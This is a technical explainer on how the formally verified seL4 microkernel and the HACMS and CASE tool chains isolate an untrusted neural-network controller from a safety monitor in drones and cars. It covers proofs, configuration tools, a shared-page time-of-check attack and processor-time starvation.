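A program can use these only through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that gives its holder specific rights over one object, such as the right to send to a particular endpoint. The kernel keeps each thread's capabilities in a table that the thread cannot write to. To use a capability, a thread makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and gives the capability's position in the table. The kernel refuses the request if the position is empty or the capability lacks the necessary right.

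The kernel also uses capabilities to control access to memory, but it checks them once, in advance. It adds a block of memory to an address space only for a thread with a capability to that block, and the processor then enforces the limits. Programs reach many devices through memory addresses, so capabilities can also control which programs can command the motors. If the designer gives the capability for the motor hardware only to the switch, no other program on that computer can command the motors directly.

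Most operating systems instead keep a list, for each file or device, of who may use it. This allows an attack known as the confused deputy. Suppose a logging service may write to any file, and a hijacked controller asks it to save a log under the name of the monitor's settings file. The operating system checks the logging service's rights, not the controller's, and lets the log overwrite the settings. A logging service built on capabilities would write using one that the controller supplied, and the controller has none for the monitor's settings. Heiser notes that all other verified kernels, and nearly all commercial embedded systems, use lists.

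Capabilities also limit how much of the kernel's memory a program can use. On another system, a program might create threads until the kernel has no memory left for other programs' threads. When seL4 starts, it gives all free memory to the first program, which divides it among the others. To create a thread, a program must give the kernel some of its own memory to hold the thread's records, so a hijacked controller can exhaust its own share but not the monitor's.

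### A controller and a monitor with one channel

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains the effect of these rules with two components, A and B, that share one endpoint. A can send to the endpoint, B can receive from it, and no other capability connects them. Suppose A is the untrusted controller, B is the safety monitor, and an attacker has complete control of A.

The attacker can do anything to A's own memory and can send B any message. When it sends one, the kernel copies the message into B's message buffer, and the state of B's thread changes from waiting to ready to run. The attacker cannot change anything else in B. A has no capability to the memory that holds the monitor's code and safety limits, so it cannot rewrite them. It has no capability to the monitor's thread either, so it cannot stop or restart the monitor.

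The attacker can still attack in two ways, by sending a message with harmful contents or by sending nothing. A monitor that waits to hear from the controller before acting could wait forever, and rules about what A may change do not help when A does nothing. The designer has to deal with silence separately, for example with a timer that wakes the monitor.

A real system of this kind contains tens of thousands of objects and capabilities, and programs can create and pass on capabilities while they run. The example holds only if the kernel's code follows the rules exactly and no sequence of system calls lets A reach more than it should.

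### From the specification to the C code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the code follows the rules. They worked with three descriptions of the same kernel, each more detailed than the one before:

- The abstract specification describes what each system call does but not how. For scheduling, it allows the kernel to pick any thread that is ready to run, or to stay idle.
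- The executable specification adds the method. Its scheduler searches a set of queues in order of priority.
- The C code is the kernel itself, which then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, the processor's own low-level language.

The team wrote its proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that rejects any step that does not follow from the previous ones. The proofs connect the descriptions through a relation called refinement. A detailed description refines a simpler one if the simpler one allows every behavior that the detailed one allows.

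To state this exactly, let s be a state of the detailed kernel and σ a state of the simpler one. Write R(σ, s) when s represents σ, for example when a linked list in memory contains the same threads as a set in the abstract specification. The team had to prove this for every step from s to s′ that the kernel can take:

If R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).

The seL4 team proved that the kernel's executable specification refines its abstract specification, and that its C code refines the executable specification. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification, a property called functional correctness. In each refinement, if the two versions of the kernel start in matching states, they still match after any number of steps. The proof covers hostile programs as well as buggy ones because it models ordinary programs as able to change their own memory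 in any way.

The refinement proof matters for security because it would fail if the C code had a flaw such as a buffer overflow. Suppose an attacker makes a system call and claims that a message is longer than the space reserved for it. A kernel that doesn't check the length copies the whole message, overwrites whatever lies beyond that space, and may end up running the attacker's code with full privilege. In the abstract specification, a system call has its stated effect or returns an error, and no permitted step overwrites unrelated data. C code with this flaw could therefore take a step that matches none in the specification.

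The team used similar reasoning to rule out other common faults. In C, some operations, such as using a null pointer (a memory address that points to nothing), have undefined results, so the team had to prove that the kernel never performs them. It also proved that every system call finishes, so no request can send the kernel into an endless loop.

Much of the proof establishes invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every system call. One invariant is that a capability to a thread points to memory that contains a thread. This is hard to maintain because the kernel deletes objects and reuses their memory, and a leftover reference could let a program treat one kind of object as another. seL4 records which capabilities descend from which, and the invariants guarantee that if the capability for a free block has no descendants, nothing in the block is still in use. The kernel therefore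 only has to check one pointer before it reuses the memory.

Testing and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144. Many were typos or failures to update all the code after a change. In one case, the hardware used 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero. Klein and colleagues report that many of the defects could have crashed the kernel or created security holes.

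Nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the proved code since 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. Users and developers have found defects in code outside the proofs, including the boot code, the multicore version and the code that manages the hardware. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists two that also affected proved configurations on Arm processors. The difference suggests that the proofs work, since the same developers wrote both kinds of code. Tests of CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, provide similar evidence. Researchers used about six years of processor time to search for wrong-code errors in its proved middle stages and found none, although they found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

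A mistake in the abstract specification would still carry over into the C code. However, the specification is easier to review because it uses simpler concepts and is only about a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation.

### Authority confinement, integrity and confidentiality

Functional correctness lets people reason about the kernel from its specification alone, but it does not show that the specification isolates components from each other. Sewell and colleagues proved two theorems about this isolation, and later work added a third. All three use an access control policy P, in which the designer lists what each component may do to each of the others, such as read its data or send it a message. The capabilities in the running system must not give any component more access than P allows.

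**Authority confinement** means that this stays true. Let auth(s) be everything that the capabilities and kernel objects in state s allow the components to do. In simplified notation, for every state s′ that can follow s:

if auth(s) ⊆ P, then auth(s′) ⊆ P.

In the example, P does not let A write to B's memory. The theorem guarantees that A will never gain that right, whatever system calls it makes.

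**Integrity** means that a component can change only what the policy lets it change. Suppose A runs and takes the system from s to s′, including through any system calls it makes. For every piece of data x in the system:

if x differs between s and s′, then P allows A to change x.

The integrity theorem limits what A can change in one step. The authority confinement theorem guarantees that the same policy still applies at the next step, so the limit holds for as long as the system runs.

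The theorems hold only for some policies. For integrity, the designer cannot give isolated components write access to each other. The designer also has to be careful with the "grant" right, which lets a thread send capabilities along with its messages. An untrusted controller does not need this right on its channel to the monitor.

**Confidentiality** means that a component cannot obtain information about another without permission. The property proved for seL4 is called intransitive noninterference. If the policy provides no direct or indirect path for information to flow from component C to component B, then B observes exactly the same thing in any two runs of the system that differ only in C's secrets.

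"Intransitive" means that permission does not pass along a chain. If the untrusted controller may inform the monitor and the monitor may inform the switch, the controller still may not inform the switch directly, and its information can reach the switch only through what the monitor sends. A designer who wants every command to go through the monitor needs this kind of rule.

Refinement alone does not guarantee that confidentiality proved for the specification also holds for the code. The specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, so a kernel could base its choice on a secret and still satisfy the specification, and other programs could learn the secret by seeing which threads ran. The confidentiality proof therefore requires a fixed schedule for groups of threads called domains, and it protects domains from each other but not threads within the same domain. It covers leaks through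 data stored in the kernel, but not timing channels, where a program infers a secret from how long something takes.

Runtime assurance depends most on integrity, supported by authority confinement. Together they stop the untrusted controller from corrupting the monitor or recovery controller. They also stop it from bypassing the switch or recapturing control within the computer, provided that the policy gives only the switch access to the motors and does not let the untrusted controller release the recovery controller. Confidentiality matters less because the safety argument already allows for the worst possible command, even from an attacker who knows the monitor's exact limits.

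Cryptographic keys are an exception. If the ground station can release the recovery controller, an attacker who steals the station's key can too. Timing channels could leak this key, but the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that they do not affect the integrity or functional correctness proofs.

None of the three theorems guarantees that the monitor runs on time. The seL4 proofs also cover availability, meaning that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources, but guaranteeing a program a share of processor time requires additional mechanisms.

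### Domain schedules that a system can load

Until 2026, the domain schedule was part of the kernel's code. Developers had to rebuild the kernel to give one domain more time, and a vehicle could not change its schedule in flight. *Runtime Domain Schedules* (Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic, 2025) proposed a more flexible design, which seL4 15.0.0 introduced on 31 March 2026 (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release*, 2026).

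The kernel now keeps a table in which each entry contains a domain and a length of time. An entry of (0, 0) marks the end of a schedule, so one table can hold several:

(monitor, 2), (controller, 8), (0, 0), (monitor, 5), (controller, 5), (0, 0)

The monitor gets 2 units of time in every 10 when the start position is the first entry, and 5 in every 10 when it is the fourth. The kernel changes the start position in one step. Klein and colleagues suggest using one schedule when an aircraft's wheels are up and another when they are down.

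Only a program that holds the domain capability can change the table or the start position. The confidentiality proof already assumed that no program held this capability once the system was running, so a startup program can load the schedule and delete the capability without invalidating the proof. If the designer keeps the capability so that the vehicle can change schedules, the program that holds it can take time away from the monitor and becomes part of the trusted computing base. The choice between the wheels-up and wheels-down schedules also depends on a sensor, so a false reading could select the wrong one, much as a false weight-on-skids reading would select the wrong control gains.

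### From the C code to the binary

A compiler translates seL4's C code into the binary instructions that the processor runs, and a mistake in the translation could mean that what was proved about the C code is false of the binary. The seL4 developers use the compiler GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and almost certainly contains bugs. The C language is also ambiguous in places, so a line might mean one thing in the proof and another in the compiled binary.

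The seL4 team guards against compiler bugs by checking the compiler's output, a method called translation validation. CompCert, by contrast, is a compiler that has itself been proved correct. After GCC has compiled the seL4 kernel, automatic tools prove that the binary behaves as the functional correctness proof assumes the C code behaves. The check covers only that binary, so bugs in GCC matter only if they affect it. This removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, along with the linker, which combines the compiled pieces into one file.

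The automatic tools include two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the seL4 Foundation considers less trustworthy than Isabelle/HOL. An error would go undetected only if the compiler introduced it and the check missed it, which is much less likely than a compiler bug alone.

*The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group that created the kernel, lists this proof for two architectures, ARMv7 (32-bit Arm) and 64-bit RISC-V. An architecture is the set of instructions that a family of processors can execute. On the 64-bit Arm chips common in drones and cars, designers still have to trust GCC to compile the kernel correctly.

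### The proofs on each processor

The proofs apply to particular configurations of the kernel on particular chips. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with more recent announcements from Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification.

| Configuration | Functional correctness reaches | Integrity and confidentiality | Can host virtual machines | Floating-point hardware |
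|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, standard | Binary | Yes | No | No |
| 32-bit Arm with floating point | C code | No | No | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm in hypervisor mode | C code | No | Yes | No |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | C code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Binary | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | C code | No | No | Yes |

The last two columns describe the configurations that the proofs cover, not the limits of the chips. Control software constantly does arithmetic on fractional numbers. Floating-point hardware does this arithmetic quickly, and without it a monitor must use slower software.

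The most recent proofs are for 64-bit Arm, where Proofcraft proved functional correctness in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. 64-bit Arm is the only configuration with all three proofs that can also host a virtual machine, so it suits a vehicle that runs its neural network under Linux next to a small monitor. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021) announced the same three proofs for RISC-V, but without virtual machines.

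The extent of the proof also depends on the hardware. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* reports that verification support now exists for every Arm platform that seL4 runs on. For RISC-V, the Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists a proof configuration for only one physical board, the HiFive Unleashed. The x86 proof does not cover the fast path, a shortcut in the kernel for the most common kinds of message.

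### Hardware features outside the proofs

According to *Verified Configurations*, no proved configuration takes account of three things:

- **Address translation for devices.** Network cards, cameras and graphics processors can use direct memory access, which bypasses the processor's protection. A unit called an IOMMU, or SMMU on Arm chips, can restrict them, but the proofs do not cover the kernel's management of it. They assume that such devices are absent or well behaved.
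- **Debugging and profiling interfaces.** Developers use these to inspect a running system and measure its speed.
- **Startup.** The proofs begin once the kernel has loaded and reached a correct initial state.

The gap in device access particularly affects machine learning, because neural networks usually run on a graphics processor or similar chip with direct access to memory.

The proofs also cover only one processor core at a time, while most modern chips have several. In the talk *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, Proofcraft engineer Lewis (2024) says the claim that seL4 is the world's most highly assured kernel holds only on a single core. The proofs assume that nothing interferes with a system call while it runs. If two cores run the same kernel at once, one may change a list while the other is reading it, and the refinement argument no longer applies.

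Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a "multikernel", in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. If the copies do not share kernel data, each one still runs as a single sequence of steps, so the team can build on the existing proofs. Programs on different cores can still work together. Germany's Cyberagentur, a government agency for cybersecurity research, is funding part of the work through a joint project between Proofcraft and the company Kry10. The roadmap schedules completion for the third quarter of 2028.

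Until then, a designer who wants the full proofs to apply has to run the monitor and the untrusted controller on the same core. A multicore version of seL4 exists and would give a neural network more computing power, but only testing and review support that kernel's isolation, as with an ordinary kernel.

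## How does a design on paper become partitions that are enforced?

The integrity theorem guarantees that seL4 enforces an access control policy, but people have to write the policy, and the tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities in a running system have to match it. Programs create these objects and capabilities, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* warns that a configuration error could breach the system's security. If a mistake in one of those programs gives the untrusted controller a capability to the memory page that controls the motors, the kernel will let the controller command the motors directly. The safety argument then fails even though the kernel's proofs still hold.

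The HACMS researchers built tools that generate the capabilities from an engineer's description of a system as a set of components and connections.

### A drone on paper

Consider a drone with seven software components, each in its own partition:

- The radio receives routes from the ground station.
- The camera software finds objects in its images.
- The planner is a neural network that uses the routes and objects to choose commands. It is the untrusted controller.
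- The geofence monitor is the safety monitor. It keeps the drone inside an area that engineers fixed before take-off. It reads the position sensors itself, checks each of the planner's commands, and forwards the command to the switch along with its decision.
- The recovery controller gets the drone's position from the monitor and computes a command that steers back towards the middle of the area.
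- The switch passes on either the planner's command or the recovery controller's command.
- The actuator driver receives commands from the switch and is the only program with a capability to the motor hardware.

The table shows the designer's policy. Each row lists what one component may change in the others.

| Component | Radio | Camera | Planner | Monitor | Switch | Recovery controller | Actuator driver |
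|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | itself | – | message | – | – | – | – |
| Camera | – | itself | message | – | – | – | – |
| Planner | – | – | itself | message | – | – | – |
| Monitor | – | – | – | itself | message | message | – |
| Switch | – | – | – | – | itself | – | message |
| Recovery controller | – | – | – | – | message | itself | – |
| Actuator driver | – | – | – | – | – | – | itself |

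Let W(A) be the set of components that A may change, including A itself. Two rows of the table give:

W(camera) = {camera, planner}

W(planner) = {planner, monitor}

Nothing outside W(A) changes when A runs, by the integrity theorem, and W(A) never grows, by authority confinement. An attacker who controls both the camera and the planner can therefore change only those two components and, in the monitor, the message buffer and whether the thread is ready to run. The switch is in neither W(camera) nor W(planner), so the attacker cannot alter it, and only the monitor and the recovery controller can send it anything.

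However, a flaw in the monitor's code for reading messages might let the planner take over the monitor and gain all the access in the monitor's row. The planner could then approve its own commands without changing the switch's code. Because the planner runs under Linux, a designer should assume that an attacker can take it over. The monitor's own code is then the main obstacle between the attacker and the motors.

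### From the model to the running system

The partitions protect the switch only if the real capabilities match the table. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes the tools that HACMS used to build software from such models for a quadcopter and for Boeing's Little Bird helicopter.

| Tool | Job | Proved by machine | Tested, reviewed or assumed |
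|---|---|---|---|
| AADL | Describes components, connections and timing | Nothing by itself | That the model describes the real system |
| AGREE | Checks that the components' promises add up to the system's requirements | That they do, in the model | That each component keeps its promises, and that the model's assumptions about timing hold |
| Resolute | Builds a safety or security argument from the model | That the model satisfies the written rules | That the rules are sound |
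| Ivory | Language for writing components | Memory safety, by type checking | The compiler, and whether a component computes the right answer |
| CAmkES | Generates the code that connects components | One kind of remote procedure call | The other kinds of connection |
| capDL | Lists every kernel object and capability | That components have the same access to each other as in the CAmkES description | That the description is what the designer wanted |
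| Initialiser | Creates the listed objects and capabilities at startup | The algorithm | The program that implements it |
| Trusted Build | Generates the whole system from the AADL model | The message queues on seL4 | Most of the tool |

**AADL** (Architecture Analysis and Design Language) is an industry standard for describing the hardware and software of real-time systems. An engineer lists the processors, data buses and programs, how often each program runs, and which programs exchange data. The model treats each program as a black box. If it has no connection between two components, no data should flow between them, as with the blank cells in the drone's table.

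A model can leave things out or include things that nobody enforces. On the Little Bird, the AADL model contained the network links between the mission computer, flight computer and ground station. Rockwell Collins reports that the generated code did not implement those links, so developers had to make them correct by hand. On an early version of the quadcopter, older flight software communicated in ways that did not appear in the model.

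**AGREE** uses contracts, which state what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The drone's monitor might assume that the position it receives is accurate to within two metres, and guarantee that it approves a command only if the drone will stay recoverable. AGREE uses a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, to test whether the components' guarantees together imply the guarantee for the whole system. If they do not, it produces a counterexample. AGREE does not check that individual programs meet their contracts, so engineers have to show that separately, for example by testing.

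Rockwell Collins used AGREE on the part of the Little Bird's software that controls what each ground station may do. Under NATO's protocol for controlling drones, a station needs level 4 to steer the aircraft. AGREE proved that a navigation command reaches the component that acts on it only when the current level is at least 4.

AGREE found a counterexample to a similar property about changing flight modes. A ground station with level 4 sends a command to change mode, and the software accepts it. Before the software finishes carrying it out, the station gives up control and its level drops to 0. The helicopter then changes mode with nobody in control. The team concluded that the property was probably wrong, because the station's level mattered when the command arrived, not when the mode changed. A runtime assurance system can have the same gap between a check and the action that depends on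 it, and there it can be dangerous.

The team also listed its model's assumptions and admitted that two were false. The model assumed that programs never interrupt each other, but the real ones did. Rockwell Collins argued that this would not affect the properties it proved, because each program runs for much less time than the interval between its runs. The model also assumed that a new message replaces an old one, but the real software queued messages. This difference produced a counterexample that could not happen on the real helicopter.

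**Resolute** builds an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports smaller claims, which in turn support a larger one. Engineers write rules for what counts as support. Under one rule, a program's memory counts as protected if the model lists its operating system as seL4. seL4's proofs justify that rule, but Resolute assumes the rule without checking the proofs.

On a simplified model of the quadcopter, the rules required every command that reaches the motor controller to have passed through the decryption component. Resolute traced the connections backwards and confirmed that this held. It rejected a version in which a safety controller could send messages without going through decryption. Designers of runtime assurance systems could easily make this mistake, since a recovery controller needs a route to the motors and engineers may trust it too readily. A similar rule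 for the example drone would let the actuator driver accept commands only from the switch.

The components can be written in **Ivory**, a programming language from the software company Galois that compiles to a restricted form of C. Pointers can never be null, arrays have a fixed length, and programs cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses. The type checker rejects any program that breaks these rules, so an Ivory component should not have a buffer overflow that lets an attacker take it over. This makes Ivory a good language for the monitor's message-reading code.

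Memory safety does not make the monitor's decisions correct. An Ivory monitor could compare feet with metres, or approve commands it should refuse, without breaking any of the language's rules. Boeing's engineers found that some of Ivory's protections can hide mistakes. If a program tries to read an entry beyond the end of an array, Ivory wraps around to the beginning. Suppose a monitor has a table of altitude limits for ten zones and a mistake makes it look up an eleventh. It gets the limit for the first zone, which looks plausible, so the monitor uses the wrong limit even though its memory is not corrupted.

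The Ivory compiler had also not been formally verified when the HACMS project ended in 2017. The compiler inserts checks for arithmetic errors such as division by zero, and the quadcopter's software contained about 2,500 of these checks. The team hoped to prove that they never fail, but the model checker it tried could not handle the whole program. Developers therefore had to decide what the software would do if a check failed in flight.

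**CAmkES** is a component platform for seL4. It offers three kinds of connection:

- A remote procedure call lets one component run a function in another and wait for the result.
- An event is a signal that carries no data.
- A dataport is a block of memory that two components share.

The developer writes the components, and CAmkES generates the code that connects them. For one kind of remote procedure call, it also generates a proof that calling a function in another component has the same effect as calling it locally. The proof assumes that the code at the other end is valid too, and Rockwell Collins warns that it does not apply if the other end is malicious or is a Linux virtual machine. This is the case for the drone's connection from the planner to the monitor, so the monitor has to check every message itself.

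Another danger of remote procedure calls is that the component running the function can fail to return, leaving the caller waiting forever. The monitor should therefore never call the planner. Trusted Build lets components communicate instead through a small go-between component that holds a queue of messages. The sender adds messages and the receiver removes them, so neither depends on the other to return. For each go-between, Trusted Build also generates a proof that adding and removing messages works correctly, including when the queue is full or empty.

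**capDL** is a language for listing every kernel object in a system and what holds a capability to it. CAmkES generates this list from its component description, with a proof that if the objects are grouped by component, the groups have the same access to each other as in the description. For the drone, the proof rules out a stray capability that would let the planner write to the switch.

The initialiser is the first program to run after the kernel starts. It creates the objects and capabilities in the capDL list. Researchers have proved, for a detailed mathematical model of the initialiser, that its algorithm leaves the system in the state the list describes. The proof does not cover the program that runs. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* notes that this is still more formal proof than would be required by the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard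 for evaluating security.

Trusted Build connects these tools. It reads the AADL model, writes the CAmkES description and the communication code, sets the programs' priorities and schedules, and builds the file that the computer loads. Most of Trusted Build has no formal proof, but its developers kept the transformations simple so that people could inspect them. When Rockwell Collins wrote its report, the Red Team, which had full access to the tool's source code, had found no security violations in the code that Trusted Build generated.

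The worst mistakes occurred at the interfaces between tools. Ivory and Trusted Build each generated a definition of the same data structure, but one buffer in it was 300 bytes long in Ivory's definition and 67 in Trusted Build's. When an Ivory function cleared the buffer by writing 300 zeros, 233 of them landed past its end and overwrote the return address, which crashed the program. Ivory is designed to prevent such buffer overflows. In another case, CAmkES, Trusted Build and Ivory all stored time as a 64-bit number but with different units and starting points, a mismatch the C compiler could not detect. A monitor with the same fault could miscalculate the age of a position reading.

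Together, the tools do not produce a single proof about the whole vehicle. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the connection between the proofs and the high-level security analysis as informal.

### One careless shared page

Suppose the planner starts sending whole routes instead of single commands. Copying long routes between components takes time, so an engineer puts them in a shared page of memory. The planner can write to the page, and the monitor and switch can read it. The monitor now checks the route and, instead of forwarding it, sends the switch a yes or a no.

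In the drone's table, the planner's entry under "Switch" changes from a dash to "shared page". This one change lets a hostile planner defeat the monitor:

1. The planner writes a safe route to the page.
2. The monitor reads the route and approves it.
3. The planner replaces it with a route that leaves the permitted area.
4. The switch reads the new route and passes it to the motors.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. It requires no flaw in the monitor, switch or kernel. The original design prevented it because the kernel copied each message into the monitor's buffer, where the planner could no longer change it. An attacker who controls only the camera has no access to the page, but would gain it by taking over the planner.

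Nearly every guarantee in the tool chain still holds. The integrity theorem allows the planner to change whatever the policy permits, which now includes the data that the switch acts on. CAmkES proves that the capabilities match its description, and the description includes the shared page. Ivory's guarantees also hold, since neither component misuses its memory.

Whether AGREE finds the problem depends on how the engineer models time. If all the components in the model run in step, the monitor and switch read the same route at the same instant, and the contracts pass. If each component has its own clock, AGREE can find the case in which the planner runs between the other two. But AGREE freezes a component's inputs while the component runs, so it would miss a monitor that reads the page twice in one run and gets two different routes. Resolute would find the shared page if an engineer had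 written the rule that the switch receives routes only from the monitor.

The simplest fix is for the monitor to copy the route into its own memory, check the copy and give the switch that copy. The copy can be in a shared page, as long as only the monitor can write to it. On a single processor core, a schedule that runs the monitor and switch back to back would also keep the planner from running between them, but the safety argument would then depend on nobody changing the schedule.

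### What proving the monitor would take

A monitor could have perfect isolation and still approve a command that takes the drone out of the area. To prove that it does not, someone would need:

- a precise specification, which for the drone is the rule that the monitor approves a command only if every state the drone could reach within the delay δ is recoverable;
- a proof that the code follows the specification for every input, including the effects of rounding in floating-point arithmetic;
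- a proof that each check finishes, with a limit on how long it takes;
- evidence that the recoverable set and δ describe the real drone in real wind.

The last item is a question about physics, so it needs flight tests and engineering analysis as well as mathematics. The seL4 team's method can be used for the rest. The team's tool translates C into Isabelle/HOL, the system that checks the kernel's proofs. It also works on other components, including C that Ivory generates, but people still have to write the proofs. DARPA's next program developed another approach, in which people write only the specification and a tool generates both the code and its proof.

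### The CASE program

DARPA's Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) program aimed to let ordinary systems engineers use such methods. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes BriefCASE, a set of tools that builds on AADL, AGREE and Resolute.

BriefCASE starts with an AADL model of a system that does its job but has no special protection. Analysis tools look for weaknesses in the model and suggest security requirements, which the engineer accepts or rejects with a written reason. The engineer then chooses from a library of changes that the tool can make automatically. The main ones are:

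- A filter blocks messages that do not have the required form.
- A monitor raises an alert when a running component breaks a stated condition.
- A switch blocks messages when a monitor raises an alert.
- Attestation checks whether software on another computer is trustworthy.
- Virtualisation moves a component into a virtual machine.

To add a filter, for example, BriefCASE inserts the component, connects it, adds its contract for AGREE to check and updates the Resolute argument. This gives engineers fewer chances to forget a connection or leave an old route open.

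Cofer and colleagues' example is a surveillance drone much like the one in the table. Its mission computer originally had a radio, a planner running on Linux, a program that divided flight plans into stages, and a link to the flight computer. The analysis tools identified the ground station and the planner as the main sources of attack and led to seven new requirements. The engineers added filters for the radio messages and the planner's flight plans, a geofence monitor, and a second monitor that raises an alert if the planner stops responding. They also moved the planner into a virtual machine on seL4. The team ran the system on a small Arm computer and reports that it resisted a variety of cyberattacks.

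Attestation protects the drone from a ground station that an attacker has altered. The drone sends the station a request containing a fresh random number, so the station cannot replay an old answer. A program on the station measures the control software and returns signed evidence. If the evidence is satisfactory, the drone adds the station to a list, and a gate lets through only messages from stations on that list. The measuring program runs under Linux, so an attacker might have altered it too. A second program, running on seL4 outside the Linux virtual machine, measures both the Linux kernel and the first program.

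BriefCASE uses a tool called SPLAT to generate the code for components such as filters and monitors from their AGREE contracts. SPLAT also proves that the code, down to the binary, means exactly what the contract means. It relies on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct. Unlike Ivory's memory safety, this proof rules out errors such as a reversed comparison, unless the contract contains the same error.

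CakeML programs periodically pause to reclaim unused memory. Cofer and colleagues had no trouble with the pauses but advise considering them where timing must be strictly predictable. In a runtime assurance system, the longest pause would have to be included in δ.

Generated code has also worked in a runtime assurance system for a learned controller. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that uses a neural network to steer along a runway or taxiway. The network estimates the position of the centre line from camera images. Three monitors estimate the same position from satellite navigation, motion sensors and conventional image processing. One component selects the monitor with the highest confidence, and another tells the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. The team generated these two components from formal specifications,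 with proofs of correctness.

To test the system, the team deliberately trained the network badly, using only images taken in the morning, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The proofs cover the decisions based on the monitors' estimates, but not the estimates, which come from conventional algorithms. If all three estimates were wrong, the generated components would work as proven and still make the wrong decision.

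### The seL4 Microkit

CAmkES is still available, but the seL4 Microkit offers a simpler way to build systems whose components do not change at runtime. The July release announcement (seL4, 2026) lists version 2.3.0. The developer writes one file that lists the programs, the channels between them and the blocks of memory that each may read or write. The drone's table translates almost directly into such a file. The careless shared page would appear there as a block that the planner can write and the switch can read, so a reviewer could find it without going through thousands of capabilities.

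Since *Microkit Release 2.1.0* (2025), seL4's Microkit has used capDL to start the system, with an initialiser written in Rust, a memory-safe language. Engineers can therefore inspect a full list of capabilities, as they can with CAmkES. But the CAmkES proofs concern the lists that CAmkES generates, and the initialiser proof concerns a mathematical model, so neither automatically covers Microkit's tools. The release also supports multiple processor cores, although the default kernel is still single-core.

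The capDL list can now cover time as well as access. seL4's *capDL Version 0.5.0 Release* (2026) added the domain schedule, which the initialiser starts once it has set up the system. In July, seL4's *capDL Version 0.6.0 Release* (2026) let engineers write the schedule in microseconds instead of timer ticks. On the standard kernel, the conversion fails at startup if a duration is not a whole number of ticks.

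## Can an attacker deny the monitor processor time?

An attacker who cannot change the monitor may still be able to stop it from running. The integrity theorem does not rule this out, because it limits what a hostile program can change, and a program can keep the processor busy without changing the monitor. The vehicle can then crash because a decision came too late, even if the decision and the monitor's code and settings were all correct. A trusted fallback therefore needs availability, meaning that it runs whenever it has to, as well as integrity.

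### What a late handover costs

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes decelerate it at 3 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a = 900/6 = 150 metres to stop.

Suppose the monitor checks the distance every 100 milliseconds, takes up to 25 milliseconds to finish a check, and the brakes respond 15 milliseconds later. In the worst case the car crosses the limit just after a check, so the delay δ is 100 + 25 + 15 = 140 milliseconds, or 0.14 seconds. A car that holds its speed covers 30 × 0.14 = 4.2 metres in that time, so the monitor must hand over control at 154.2 metres.

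If an attacker delays the monitor by one more second, the car travels another 30 metres before it brakes. That leaves 120 metres for a stop that needs 150, so the car hits the obstacle at √(900 − 2 × 3 × 120), or about 13 metres per second.

The trigger distance has to absorb the worst delay, and it grows faster if the untrusted controller accelerates towards the obstacle while the monitor is waiting:

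| Delay δ | Trigger distance if the car holds its speed | Trigger distance if it accelerates at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 m | 150 m |
| 0.14 s | 154.2 m | 158.5 m |
| 1.14 s | 184.2 m | 222.3 m |

Setting the trigger at 222.3 metres restores the guarantee for any delay up to 1.14 seconds, but the car must then keep that distance even when no one is attacking it. The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker can cause a longer delay, and no distance is enough if the attacker can hold the processor indefinitely.

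The recovery controller needs processor time for longer than the monitor does. Braking a car from 30 metres per second takes ten seconds. If the brakes hold their last command, the car might still stop safely if the controller pauses during that time, but a quadcopter needs constant corrections to stay level.

### Priorities, interrupts and time slots

The simplest way to starve a monitor is to run a program that never gives up the processor. Giving the monitor a higher priority than the untrusted controller prevents this, because the kernel always runs the highest-priority thread that is ready.

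Device drivers make it harder to choose priorities. *Scheduling-Context Capabilities* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a drone whose flight control runs ten times a second and needs 2 milliseconds each time. Its network and bus drivers have to respond much more often, so designers usually give them a higher priority. If an attacker floods the network, the driver stays busy and flight control waits, even though a missed flight-control deadline can do harm and an occasional lost packet does not. Many operating systems use priority to express how urgent a task is and have no separate way to express how important it is.

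Each interrupt makes the processor suspend whatever is running and enter the kernel. A flood of interrupts therefore also takes time from every program, even if each one needs little work.

A driver bug can deny other tasks processor time without an attacker. In the second phase of the HACMS program, a trusted, high-priority communication driver on the team's quadcopter did not properly clear its interrupt, so the device sometimes raised the same interrupt repeatedly. Other tasks fell behind schedule and the quadcopter eventually failed. The fault appeared only under heavy load, after the team had installed the full software. Rockwell Collins reports that finding and fixing it took at least one person-month, and that the team finished two weeks before a demonstration. A later version of the quadcopter kept flying while an attacker tried to exhaust its resources from inside a virtual machine.

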